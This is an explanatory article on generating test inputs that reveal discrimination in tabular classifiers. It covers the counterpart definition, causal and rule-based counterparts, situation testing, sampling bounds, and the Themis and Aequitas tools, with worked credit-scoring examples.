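# Generating test inputs that reveal discrimination in tabular classifiers: search methods and what they miss

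## What a discriminatory test input is

A tabular classifier is a program that reads one row of a table and assigns it to a class. The row might hold a loan applicant's age, income, savings and job, and the classes might be "approve" and "refuse". Developers train the classifier, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree or a neural network, on past cases, and it can learn any unequal treatment in those cases. Lenders, employers and courts use these classifiers to assess credit, screen applicants and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

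Protected or sensitive attributes, usually sex, race and age, are those that should not by themselves change the decision. The list depends on the application, and the tester fixes it in advance. Fairness testing runs the model on chosen inputs to find out whether those attributes change the decision anyway. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, the first tool to generate such tests automatically. A survey also titled *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gathered 100 papers on the subject, 89% of them from 2019 or later.

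### The definition

Most generators, the programs that produce candidate inputs and keep the discriminatory ones, work from one definition. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, state it as follows. Each attribute has a set of allowed values, and the input domain is the set of all combinations of those values. An input x in that domain is discriminatory if the domain also contains an input x′ such that

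- x and x′ agree on every non-protected attribute,
- x and x′ differ on at least one protected attribute, and
- the model puts x and x′ in different classes.

Here x′ is a counterpart of x. Papers often call x an individual discriminatory instance, or IDI.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) stresses that no single decision can breach this rule. A refused loan is not evidence of a breach until someone compares it with the decision on a counterpart. (The paper's method also changes "husband" to "wife" when it changes sex, which the strict definition does not allow.) Testing usually requires someone to know the right answer for each input, but this comparison does not, because two different answers already amount to a failure.

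Checking one input takes a handful of queries (requests to the model for a prediction). With two values for sex and five for race, the tester needs at most ten. If the ten predictions differ at all, all ten inputs are discriminatory, since each has a counterpart that the model puts in the other class. Papers count these inputs differently. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) counts both members of a pair, while the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues records only the input it was examining, so the counting convention alone can double the total.

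Zhang and colleagues' version of the Census Income data represents each person as a row of thirteen whole numbers, such as 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100. The ninth number is gender, with 1 for male and 0 for female, and the twelfth is weekly working hours. Changing the ninth number to 0 did not change the model's income prediction, so this row was not discriminatory. Their program then altered five of the non-protected numbers, four of them by a single unit, and produced a row that was discriminatory, since changing its gender did change the prediction. The new row need not appear in the census, because the definition covers every combination of values the tester allows, whether or not a real person fits it.

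Some models return a number instead of a class. For these models, *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) replaces the third condition with a requirement that the two outputs differ by more than a threshold γ, which the tester picks.

### A band beside the decision boundary

A linear credit score shows where discriminatory inputs lie. Let the lender approve when w·x + a·s + b is above 0, where x holds the non-protected attributes, s is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1, and a is positive. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, take

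score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × s − 3.

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 6 scores −0.2 if s is 0 and 0.3 if s is 1. The lender refuses the first version and approves the second, though they differ only in s. With the same debt, both versions get the loan at an income of 60 (scores of 1.8 and 2.3) and neither does at 30 (−1.2 and −0.7).

The general condition takes two lines. Refusal at s = 0 requires w·x + b ≤ 0. Approval at s = 1 requires w·x + b + a > 0, which is the same as w·x + b > −a. The decision therefore flips exactly when

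−a < w·x + b ≤ 0.

The opposite flip, approval at s = 0 and refusal at s = 1, cannot happen when a is positive. Each value of s has its own decision boundary, and the discriminatory inputs lie in the strip between the two. The strip's width is a divided by the length of w, so it depends on how heavily the score weighs s relative to the other features.

In the example, the strip covers five whole-number incomes at every debt level, such as 38 to 42 at a debt of 6. If the tester allows incomes from 1 to 200 and debts from 0 to 49, the input domain has 200 × 50 × 2 = 20,000 members. Of these, 500 are discriminatory, which gives a discrimination rate of 2.5%. Reducing a from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the rate to 0.5%.

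This is why many generators search near the decision boundary. If changing the protected attribute can move the score only slightly, then only inputs already close to the cut-off can flip, and queries about very rich or deeply indebted applicants are wasted. This reasoning fails when the effect is large. If a is 20 in the example, every applicant refused at s = 0 gets the loan at s = 1, the discrimination rate rises to 39.5%, and almost any search would succeed. In a neural network, the two boundaries also bend. They may run together for long stretches, cross, and separate again far away, which breaks the band between them into patches of uneven size. A search can find one patch and have no information about the next.

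### Group measures, and treating similar people alike

Group measures compare rates between populations. Statistical parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, and testers report the difference in approval rates as the size of the violation. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, so testing it requires knowing which applicants repaid. Generated applicants have no repayment record, so this measure suits them poorly.

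In the linear example, the approval rates over the whole domain differ by 2.5 percentage points, which equals the discrimination rate because every flip favours s = 1. Now suppose the model adds 0.5 for s = 1 at debts below 25 and subtracts 0.5 at debts of 25 or more. The flips in the two halves cancel, so the approval gap drops to zero, but 500 of the 20,000 inputs are still discriminatory. Galhotra and colleagues raised this objection to group scores. They also pointed out that a lender could approve a random 30% of one race and the wealthiest 30% of another with no gap in approval rates.

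They also proved that, over the full input domain, the group gap cannot exceed the discrimination rate. With two groups, every combination of non-protected attributes occurs once in each group, so any surplus of approvals in one must come from combinations that the model rejects in the other.

Real populations do not have that symmetry, so the guarantee fails for them. If older applicants have larger savings, a model that uses only savings will approve them more often, even though changing an applicant's age never changes its decision. In 2016 Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods without taking race as an explicit input. A test that changes only race would not have detected this. This is the largest gap in the definition, and a better search cannot close it, because a model that never receives the protected attribute has no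 discriminatory inputs, however strongly postcode or job title correlates with race.

The definition is also a narrow slice of an older idea. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that similar people should get similar treatment, and made this precise with a metric d that measures how alike two people are for the task at hand. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for every two people x and y it must satisfy

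D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. The test in this section amounts to setting d to zero for counterparts and asking nothing about anyone else. In the example, two applicants with s = 0 and a debt of 6 get opposite answers at incomes of 42 and 43. Under a sensible metric that might well count as unfair, and the counterpart test ignores it.

In exchange, the tester gets a rule that a program can check. Dwork and colleagues called access to the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that even writing down a metric for a very large population could be infeasible.

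### Global search, then local search

A domain of 20,000 inputs is small enough to check completely. But thirteen attributes with ten values each give ten trillion possible inputs, so generators search for discriminatory ones instead of checking every input.

The search method depends on what the tester can access. A white-box generator uses the model's internals, such as neuron activations or the gradients of the output with respect to each attribute. A black-box generator uses only predictions or output probabilities, which are often all an outside auditor can get. Many generators of both kinds start from seeds, usually real records from the training data.

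Udeshi and colleagues' tool, Aequitas, introduced the pattern that most later generators follow. A global search looks across the input domain for discriminatory inputs. A local search then makes small changes to the non-protected attributes of each one and checks whether the result is also discriminatory. Aequitas drew the inputs for its global search at random, and later tools put more care into that phase. *Dissecting Global Search*, by Quan, Li and colleagues, uses settings from earlier tools that allow each of 1,000 seeds at most 10 rounds of global search, and each discriminatory input that search finds up to 1,000 rounds of local search.

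The local phase relies on the assumption that discriminatory inputs cluster. Udeshi and colleagues justify this by robustness: a small change to an input seldom changes a model's output much, so if x and x′ fall in different classes, their near neighbours probably do too. This is in some tension with the fact that changing one attribute of a discriminatory input flips its class, but the linear example shows how both can hold. Away from the edges of the domain, moving a random discriminatory input's income or debt up or down by one unit gives another discriminatory input 70% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a random draw.

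For the same reason, a large total may not mean that a search found many different flaws. A local search that reports thousands of discriminatory inputs may have moved back and forth along one strip, finding the same flaw at incomes of 38, 39 and 40. If the global search never reached some other region, the local search had no starting point there.

### The five usual datasets

Researchers mostly test generators on models they train themselves, using five public datasets. The row counts and dates below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), and the protected attributes are those that Quan and colleagues vary.

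| Dataset | Rows | What the model predicts | Protected attributes | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (also called Adult) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Age, race, sex | US, 1994 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Age, sex | Germany, 1973–1975 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | Whether a customer takes a term deposit | Age | Portugal, 2008–2013 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | Reoffending within two years | Race, sex | Florida, 2013–2014 |
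| LSAC (Law School) | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam | Race, sex | US, 1991 |

These datasets are old and, apart from the census and bank data, rather small. Researchers keep using them largely because earlier papers did. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counted 118 uses of Census Income, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit in fairness articles published between 2014 and mid-2021. *FairRF* (2026) still uses all three, as well as Bank Marketing.

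These datasets have problems besides their age. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out that Adult's $50,000 income threshold was high for 1994, at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. Because the threshold defines the two classes, it affects where the decision boundary falls and who is near it. The paper offers replacements built from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1,664,500 rows. The COMPAS label records whether police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime.

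German Credit has the worst defect for this purpose because it has no usable sex attribute. The file stores sex and marital status as one variable, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* concludes that experiments which extract sex from it are noisy at best. Quan and colleagues nevertheless report 269,214 discriminatory inputs with respect to gender for a model trained on its 1,000 rows. The model may well have changed its answer in every case, but the generator probably changed something other than sex.

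## Building the pair: which attributes change and which stay fixed

Census Income records a person's sex in one column and their place in the household, such as "husband" or "wife", in another. If a tester changes only the sex column for a married man, the result is a woman listed as a husband. The strict definition accepts that row as a counterpart. The tester has to decide before searching whether the comparison is sensible, because the answer determines which inputs count as discriminatory.

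In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) show how the choice of comparator decides a discrimination case, using the example of a university that grants tenure on publication counts alone. The university rejects Clara, who has 12 papers. Mike, the "all else equal" comparator, also has 12 papers and was rejected, so comparing Clara with him gives her no grounds for complaint. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that motherhood reduces academics' publication counts. If the reduction is about six papers, the right comparison may be Vincent, the adjusted comparator, who has 18 papers and got tenure. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not argue that either comparator is wrong.

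For a table of attributes there are three options: change the protected attribute alone, also change whatever depends on it by definition, or recompute everything it causes. A variant of the lender from the previous section shows how they differ. This lender never reads sex. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, it approves when

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × h − 3

is above 0, where h is 1 if the applicant is listed as a husband and 0 otherwise.

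### Changing the protected attribute alone

This option applies the strict definition unchanged. Most generators use it because it needs only a few queries per input and no knowledge of the world.

Changing only a protected attribute such as sex assumes that the row will still describe a possible person. That is reasonable if the fixed attribute is debt, but not if it is "husband". A training set has few or no female husbands, so the model's prediction for one is close to a guess, and a changed prediction may reveal nothing about how the model treats actual women. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) acknowledges that its counterparts can be unrealistic for this reason. It corrects the worst cases with rules of thumb and suggests generative models as a better remedy.

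The lender passes this test. A husband with an income of 40 and a debt of 6 scores 0.3 and gets the loan. Changing his sex leaves h at 1 and the score at 0.3.

### Adjusting what depends on it by definition

Here the tester also writes a list of rules, such as "when sex changes from male to female, change 'husband' to 'wife'", and applies them to each copy. The number of queries stays the same. For the same applicant, h drops to 0 and the score drops to −0.2, so the lender approves the original application but refuses the changed copy.

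A small class survey suggests that people do not agree on which attributes follow from the protected one, which makes it difficult to list them. In *FairLay-ML*, a paper about a tool for inspecting classifiers, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) asked 17 students to turn a man in the Census Income dataset into a comparable woman whom the model would treat worse. Nine succeeded, changing between two and seven attributes. In 12 reviews of the results, classmates always judged the new person realistic, but in six they said she was no longer close to the original. Some students thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife. Others thought that a change of birth country made the two people too different to compare.

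Yu and colleagues also measured how often the plain flip gives the wrong answer. They generated test cases on Census Income with sex as the protected attribute, drew 100 at random, and adjusted the related attributes by hand wherever the altered person looked unnatural. Against those adjusted pairs, the plain flip had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%.

The paper gives only percentages, but they are consistent with a set of 100 cases in which the adjusted pair got the same decision in 49 and different decisions in 51. If so, the plain flip raised a false alarm in 10 of the 49 and missed 14 of the 51. It would have raised 47 alarms in all, about one in five of them false.

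In one false alarm, the model predicted an income above $50,000 for a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a husband. Changing only his sex to female moved the prediction below $50,000, so an ordinary generator would record the input as discriminatory. When "husband" was also changed to "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000. This can happen if being male and being a wife each raise the model's income estimate by a similar amount, since a female husband gets neither increase. In the missed cases, changing sex alone leaves the prediction the same, and the difference appears only when "husband" also becomes "wife".

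These rates are rough. The authors judged the cases themselves and report no measure of agreement between raters. With so few cases, the 95% intervals run from about 11% to 34% for false positives and from 17% to 41% for false negatives. The study covers one protected attribute and one dataset, which the authors chose as the simplest and most intuitive of the four their tool supports. Nobody appears to have repeated the count with independent judges, so it remains the best available estimate of an error that affects most totals in this literature.

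### Recomputing everything the attribute causes

Some attributes depend on sex or race without following from them by definition. If employers pay women less, a woman's income is partly a result of her sex, and a counterpart that keeps it fixed carries the pay gap into the comparison. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing those attributes too. Their definition needs a causal model, which is a set of equations giving each attribute as a function of its causes and of unobserved background factors U. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with attributes x and protected value a, every prediction y and every other possible protected value a′,

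P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means setting the protected attribute to a′ and recalculating every variable it affects. In words, the prediction should have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where the same person belonged to the other group.

Suppose the tester believes that sex has no effect on debt and that income = 36 + 8 × m + u, where m is 1 for men and u stands for everything else about the person. A husband has an income of 46 and a debt of 6.

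1. Abduction: work out the background factor from what is known. Here u = 46 − 36 − 8 = 2.
2. Action: set the protected attribute to its new value, m = 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate the rest with u unchanged. Income becomes 36 + 0 + 2 = 38, and "husband" becomes "wife".

The husband scores 0.9 and this counterpart scores −0.4, so the lender treats them differently. Neither of the two simpler tests would have flagged him. The table gives the scores for three husbands, all with a debt of 6.

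| Husband's income | Original score | Sex changed | "Wife" as well | Income recomputed as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3, approved | 0.3, approved | −0.2, refused | −1.0, refused |
| 46 | 0.9, approved | 0.9, approved | 0.4, approved | −0.4, refused |
| 60 | 2.3, approved | 2.3, approved | 1.8, approved | 1.0, approved |

The drawback is that the result depends on the tester's assumption that the effect of sex on income is 8. Had the tester assumed 3, the middle applicant's counterpart would earn 43, score 0.1 and get the loan. In his case, the test finds discrimination only if the assumed effect is 4 or more. Data cannot fully settle which figure is right. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, so such assumptions generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable. They advise treating the causal model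 as provisional.

They also distinguish three levels of assumption. The weakest requires knowing only which attributes the protected one does not affect. The predictor is built from those, though often there are hardly any. The second assumes hidden factors, such as a law student's knowledge, that influence the recorded attributes. The strongest specifies an exact equation for each attribute, as in the income example. Only exact equations give the tester a single counterpart for each input. Hidden factors give a distribution of counterparts, so checking one input can take many queries. A generator also invents rows unlike any in the data used to estimate the equations, and the u recovered from such a row may mean very little.

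The plain flip and the causal test can give opposite results for the same two models. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose, for simplicity, that the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that sets prices from X alone passes every flip test because it doesn't use race directly, yet it charges members of that race more than equally aggressive drivers of other races. An insurer that sets prices from X − A, which equals U, charges equally aggressive drivers the same. But it fails the flip test, because changing A while holding X fixed changes the price.

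### Models that never read the attribute

The first insurer is guaranteed to pass, since changing an attribute that a model never receives cannot change its output. More queries do not help, and a mathematical proof that the model has no discriminatory inputs would be correct but would not address the problem.

A classifier can pick up information about a protected attribute from other columns, known as proxies. Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of two ethnic groups, and the lender refuses everyone in one postcode and no one else. If 80 members of the first group live there and 20 of the second, the refusal rates are 80% and 20%. Guessing an applicant's group from the postcode alone would be right 160 times out of 200. A flip test on ethnicity finds no discriminatory inputs among the 200, because it changes ethnicity and leaves the postcode fixed.

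A list of rules would catch the lender that favours husbands, but it does not help with postcodes, because no definition ties an ethnic group to a postcode. Adding postcode to the protected list would make every difference in treatment between neighbourhoods a violation, including any that reflected real differences in risk. The remaining option is a causal account of why people live where they do. In a similar example from Kusner and colleagues, segregated housing makes location depend on race, and heavier policing in some places produces more arrests there.

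They also tested the point on survey data from 21,790 US law students. One predictor of first-year grades used every feature, and another left out race and sex. Under their assumed causal model, changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that left out race. Changing sex had little effect on either, because sex barely influenced grades or test scores in the fitted model. Akash and colleagues examined a hiring program that never reads ethnicity, but 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants got a different decision when changing their ethnicity also changed their college rank.

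EU law also distinguishes these cases, as Álvarez and Ruggieri explain. Discrimination is direct when a decision rests on the protected attribute itself, and indirect when it rests on a seemingly neutral attribute that carries the same information. Direct discrimination cannot in principle be justified, while indirect discrimination can be if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. A plain flip mainly tests for the direct kind. Álvarez and Ruggieri add that models are currently not allowed to take protected attributes as inputs. Where that is so, a plain flip is informative only about models that break the rule. Research models built on Census Income or COMPAS usually take sex and race as inputs, which makes them easier to test this way than a deployed system may be.

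### Comparing groups of similar people

Courts often want more than one pair, because a single flipped decision might be peculiar to one row and a plaintiff has to show a pattern. Situation testing, a legal technique that researchers later adapted for datasets, looks for a pattern among people who resemble the complainant. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) combines this technique with the causal counterpart.

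1. Find the k women in the data most similar to her. These form the control group.
2. Use a causal model to compute her male counterpart.
3. Find the k men most similar to that counterpart. These form the test group.
4. Subtract the test group's refusal rate from the control group's. A positive difference is a possible case of discrimination, and a confidence interval shows whether chance could explain it.

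Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where it looks for men similar to the woman herself. In the paper's example, she has a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048, while her counterpart has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The two methods therefore compare her with quite different men.

Both methods were tested on simulated loan applications and on the law school data, using groups of 15. The law school admission rule, written for the study, is a weighted sum of undergraduate grades and test scores that admits 2.3% of applicants. Neither the loan rule nor the admission rule uses a protected attribute, so changing only that attribute would have revealed no discrimination in either.

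| Data and protected attribute | People examined | Cases, ordinary method | Cases, counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | 1,712 women | 55 | 288 |
| Law school, race | About 3,500 non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Law school, sex | About 9,500 women | 77 | 78 |

The main result is for race, where using the causal model revealed nearly eight times as many cases as the ordinary method, with 244 statistically significant cases against 28. This is also a more recent indication than the FairLay-ML study of how much the choice of counterpart matters. But the causal model accounts for most of the difference between the rows. Alvarez and Ruggieri built a financial penalty for women into the loan data. For the law school, they used Kusner and colleagues' causal model, in which race affects grades and test scores substantially and sex hardly affects them, and the extra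 cases appear where that model assumes an effect. They concede that looking for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy", but reply that the result is only initial evidence, which the lender or law school can still answer by justifying its criteria.

Comparing groups also finds cases that comparing a single pair misses. In the loan data, checking each woman against her own counterpart found 376 cases. Comparing their groups of neighbours, with the woman and her counterpart included, raised this to 420. In the additional 44, the woman and her counterpart got the same decision, but the people around her fared worse than the people around him. This can happen when both are on the same side of the decision boundary and one is much closer to it. Only 272 of the 420 were statistically significant, so some of the additional cases may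 be noise.

Counterfactual situation testing examines decisions about people already in a dataset and doesn't generate new inputs, so it cannot find flaws in parts of the input domain where the dataset has nobody.

### Whether race or sex can be changed at all

All of these tests assume that a person's race or sex can change while something else about the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is a mistake about what race is. In her view, slavery, segregated housing and schooling, and unequal access to work made the racial categories what they are, so a person's address, school and job history are part of what it means to belong to a race. An otherwise identical person of another race therefore does not exist. Experiments that send employers matched résumés with different names change only the signs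 of race. She also holds that calling an act discriminatory partly means judging it wrong. That judgment requires an account of what the category means in society and of what fairness requires, which measuring an isolated effect does not provide.

Causal models have this problem too. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) discuss a 1970s case in which Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. The standard causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex through choice of department, on the assumption that each could be changed without affecting the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of the things sex supposedly causes are part of what sex is as a social status, so they can't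 be separated from it as the diagram requires.

Defenders of causal methods have several answers. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible alone, though not all together. Others say the effect of perceived race is what matters, a view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) have questioned. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, propose treating race as a summary of lower-level features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing race then means changing some of those features, and the modeller has to state which. This removes the logical difficulty, but someone still has to decide which features belong to race, and different choices lead to different verdicts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that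 counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider.

A simpler defence of the plain flip is that it tests a narrower claim. A classifier is a function from rows to classes, and a tester can change the number in the sex column while leaving every other value as it was. If the output changes, the function depends on that column at that row. Whether it does so doesn't depend on what sex and race are, or on how anyone's life would have gone if theirs were different. Kohler-Hausmann's argument therefore doesn't make the measurement meaningless, but it still limits the conclusion, since a model whose output never changes under the flip may treat people unjustly, and a changed output does not by itself prove a wrong.

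The defence applies only when the tester changes the protected attribute and nothing else. A tester who also changes "husband" to "wife", or subtracts 8,000 dollars from an income, is making a claim about people as well as about the classifier, and has to defend that claim separately.

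## Random sampling and how many queries it needs

Once the tester has decided what counts as a counterpart, the simplest way to look for discriminatory inputs is to draw people at random and check each one. Checking every possible person is rarely feasible. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* gives the number of possible inputs for eight benchmark datasets, ranging from 9.2 million to 4.13 quadrillion. The table shows five of these datasets, with the time a complete check would take at 1,000 predictions a second.

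| Dataset | Real records | Possible inputs | Time for a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 2.6 hours |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 145 million | 1.7 days |
| Census Income | 45,222 | 4.81 billion | 56 days |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 8.85 billion | 102 days |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.13 quadrillion | 131,000 years |

A model on the tester's own machine may run much faster, but even at ten million predictions a second, covering the KDD domain would take 13 years. Domain sizes also depend on which attributes the tester includes and how finely the tester divides each one. Udeshi and colleagues, for example, put the domain of their Census Income models at about one million inputs.

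The number of queries per draw grows with the number of protected combinations. The ten queries for sex and race become 740 if age is also protected and can be any whole number from 17 to 90. The tester can stop as soon as two predictions differ, so discriminatory inputs often take few queries to confirm, and most queries go to people whose prediction never changes.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose that a fraction p of the input domain is discriminatory, and that every draw is independent and equally likely to pick any member. The first draw is a hit with probability p. Otherwise the tester has used one draw and is back at the start. The expected number of draws E therefore satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives

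E = 1/p.

This average is a poor budget, because when p is small a tester who makes 1/p draws has only about a 63% chance of any hit. All n draws miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of inputs reveal discrimination, the probability that n independent random samples all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability has to fall to 0.05, so n is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

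| Discrimination rate p | Average draws to the first hit | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Queries for those draws, at ten per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 | 36 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| 0.04% | 2,500 | 7,488 | 74,880 |

These rates are realistic. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) calculated the exact rates for three models and got similar values. An hour of random sampling on these models found 2,257, 75 and 12 discriminatory inputs.

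The same equation also lets a tester bound p after finding nothing. If n draws produce no hits, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, the largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of that result. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thorough the detection was. The bound on p also depends on how thorough the check is. If the check changes only sex and leaves "husband" in place, 3/n bounds the rate of inputs that fail that check, but not the rate of those that would fail only when "husband" also becomes "wife".

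None of these formulas includes the size of the domain, so detecting a rate of 0.04% takes about 7,500 draws whether the domain has nine million members or four quadrillion. Size does affect how many discriminatory inputs could remain when sampling finds none. After 10,000 draws without a hit on the Census Income domain, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%, so up to about 1.4 million inputs could still be discriminatory.

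### Themis

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses random sampling both to measure discrimination and to find examples of it. The user supplies the program under test, the values each attribute can take, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error, and Themis estimates two discrimination scores.

The causal score is the discrimination rate, and the group score is the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. With several protected attributes, each combination of their values is a group.

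To estimate the causal score, Themis works as follows.

1. Draw an input uniformly at random and query the model.
2. Query its counterparts one by one until the decision changes or no counterparts remain. Store the answers, so that no input costs a second query.
3. Calculate p̂, the share of the r inputs drawn so far that were discriminatory.
4. Once r has passed a preset minimum, stop if z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/r) is below the margin ε. Otherwise draw again, up to a preset maximum.

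Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. For the group score, Themis sets the protected attributes to each group's values in turn and estimates that group's approval rate using the same stopping rule.

This rule works well for large rates. At 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, it requires at most 664 draws, and 196 when p̂ is 8%. But when p̂ is 0.1%, three draws satisfy the formula, so the preset minimum determines when sampling stops. Suppose that minimum is 100 draws and the true rate is 0.04%. Themis would then finish without a hit 96% of the time, and with no hits, both the estimated rate and its calculated error are zero. For the same 100 draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate.

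A margin of five percentage points is also far too wide for a rate this small. Around an estimate of 0.04%, it covers everything from no discrimination to more than a hundred times the estimate. To compare two models with low rates, a tester needs a margin proportional to the rate. Getting within a tenth of the true rate at 95% confidence takes about

384 × (1 − p)/p

draws. That is 4,400 at a rate of 8%, 384,000 at 0.1% and 960,000 at 0.04%. Finding one example of rare discrimination is therefore much cheaper than measuring how rare it is.

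### What Themis found

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models, which they trained on Census Income or German Credit using eight systems. Four of the systems, which produced 12 of the models, were designed to avoid discrimination. One of these models was a modified decision tree, trained on the census data to be fair with respect to gender. Its group score for gender was only 0.52%, but its causal score, the share of inputs whose prediction changed when their gender was changed, was 11.27%. The group score was low because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The model's causal score for race, which its training had not tried to control, was 38.4%.

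The paper found no clear evidence that the fairness-aware methods discriminated less than ordinary ones. The ordinary versions usually did better, except for logistic regression.

The results also give an idea of the sampling error. Over the full domain, the group score cannot exceed the causal score, yet the measured group score is higher in seven of the comparisons, by up to 1.7 percentage points (8.9% against 7.2%). Both scores are estimates, so sampling error is the most likely explanation. This makes small differences elsewhere in the results doubtful, such as 0.32% against 0.37%, but not a gap as large as the one for the decision tree.

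Themis can also search for the sets of attributes that matter most. A model with 13 attributes has 8,191 possible sets, and estimating a score for each would be slow. Adding an attribute to a set can never lower its score, because a tester who may change both race and sex can still flip any decision that changing race alone would flip. Themis therefore starts with single attributes and moves to larger sets, skipping any that contain a set whose score has already passed a chosen threshold.

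With a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for the causal score and 2,849 for the group score. A few extreme cases inflate those averages, and the geometric means are only 26 and 151. For one model, the causal search still needed 200,528 of 235,625 tests. Pruning helps most when many small sets pass the threshold. On one credit model, lowering the threshold from 70% to 60% cut the number of tests from 3,413 to 10.

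For the decision tree trained to be fair on gender, the search found that changing gender, race and marital status together could flip the decision for 77.2% of inputs. The scores for changing each one alone were 11.2% for gender, 36.6% for race and 36.1% for marital status, so a tester who checked only gender would have missed most of the discrimination. However, pruning establishes only that the sets it skips also score above the threshold.

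### Aequitas: searching around each hit

Uniform sampling counts the discriminatory inputs it finds but doesn't use them to choose later draws. The next draw is as likely to land in a distant part of the domain as near the input just found. Udeshi and colleagues designed Aequitas to use these inputs. Its global search samples as Themis does, and its local search starts from the discriminatory inputs that the global search finds.

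A local step picks one non-protected attribute, moves it up or down by one unit and checks the new input against all its counterparts. The next step starts from that new input, whether or not it was discriminatory, so the search follows a winding path instead of staying next to the original hit. Aequitas has three variants, which differ in how they choose each step:

- Aequitas random gives every attribute, and both directions, the same probability throughout.
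- Aequitas semi-directed also picks attributes evenly, but learns a direction for each. If raising working hours gives a discriminatory input, it becomes more likely to raise them next time, and if not, less likely.
- Aequitas fully-directed learns directions in the same way and also becomes more likely to pick attributes whose changes have produced discriminatory inputs.

In the experiments, each result shifted a probability by 0.001, so moving a direction's probability from 0.5 to 1 took 500 consistent results. Larger shifts would speed up learning, but Udeshi and colleagues warn that they can overshoot and leave some discriminatory region unexplored.

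The evaluation of Aequitas covered six income classifiers trained on Census Income, with gender as the protected attribute. One was a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both) that other researchers had designed to be fair. On that model, 3.45% of the inputs from uniform sampling were discriminatory, compared with 39.4% for Aequitas's random variant, 65.2% for the semi-directed one and 70.3% for the fully-directed one. Most of the gain came from searching near known discriminatory inputs, and most of the rest came from learning which directions to search in.

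Aequitas was also faster. For a small neural network, uniform sampling took 6,157 seconds to produce 10,000 discriminatory inputs, while the fully-directed variant of Aequitas took 208 seconds. Later generators improve on both phases, for instance by using gradients to choose each step.

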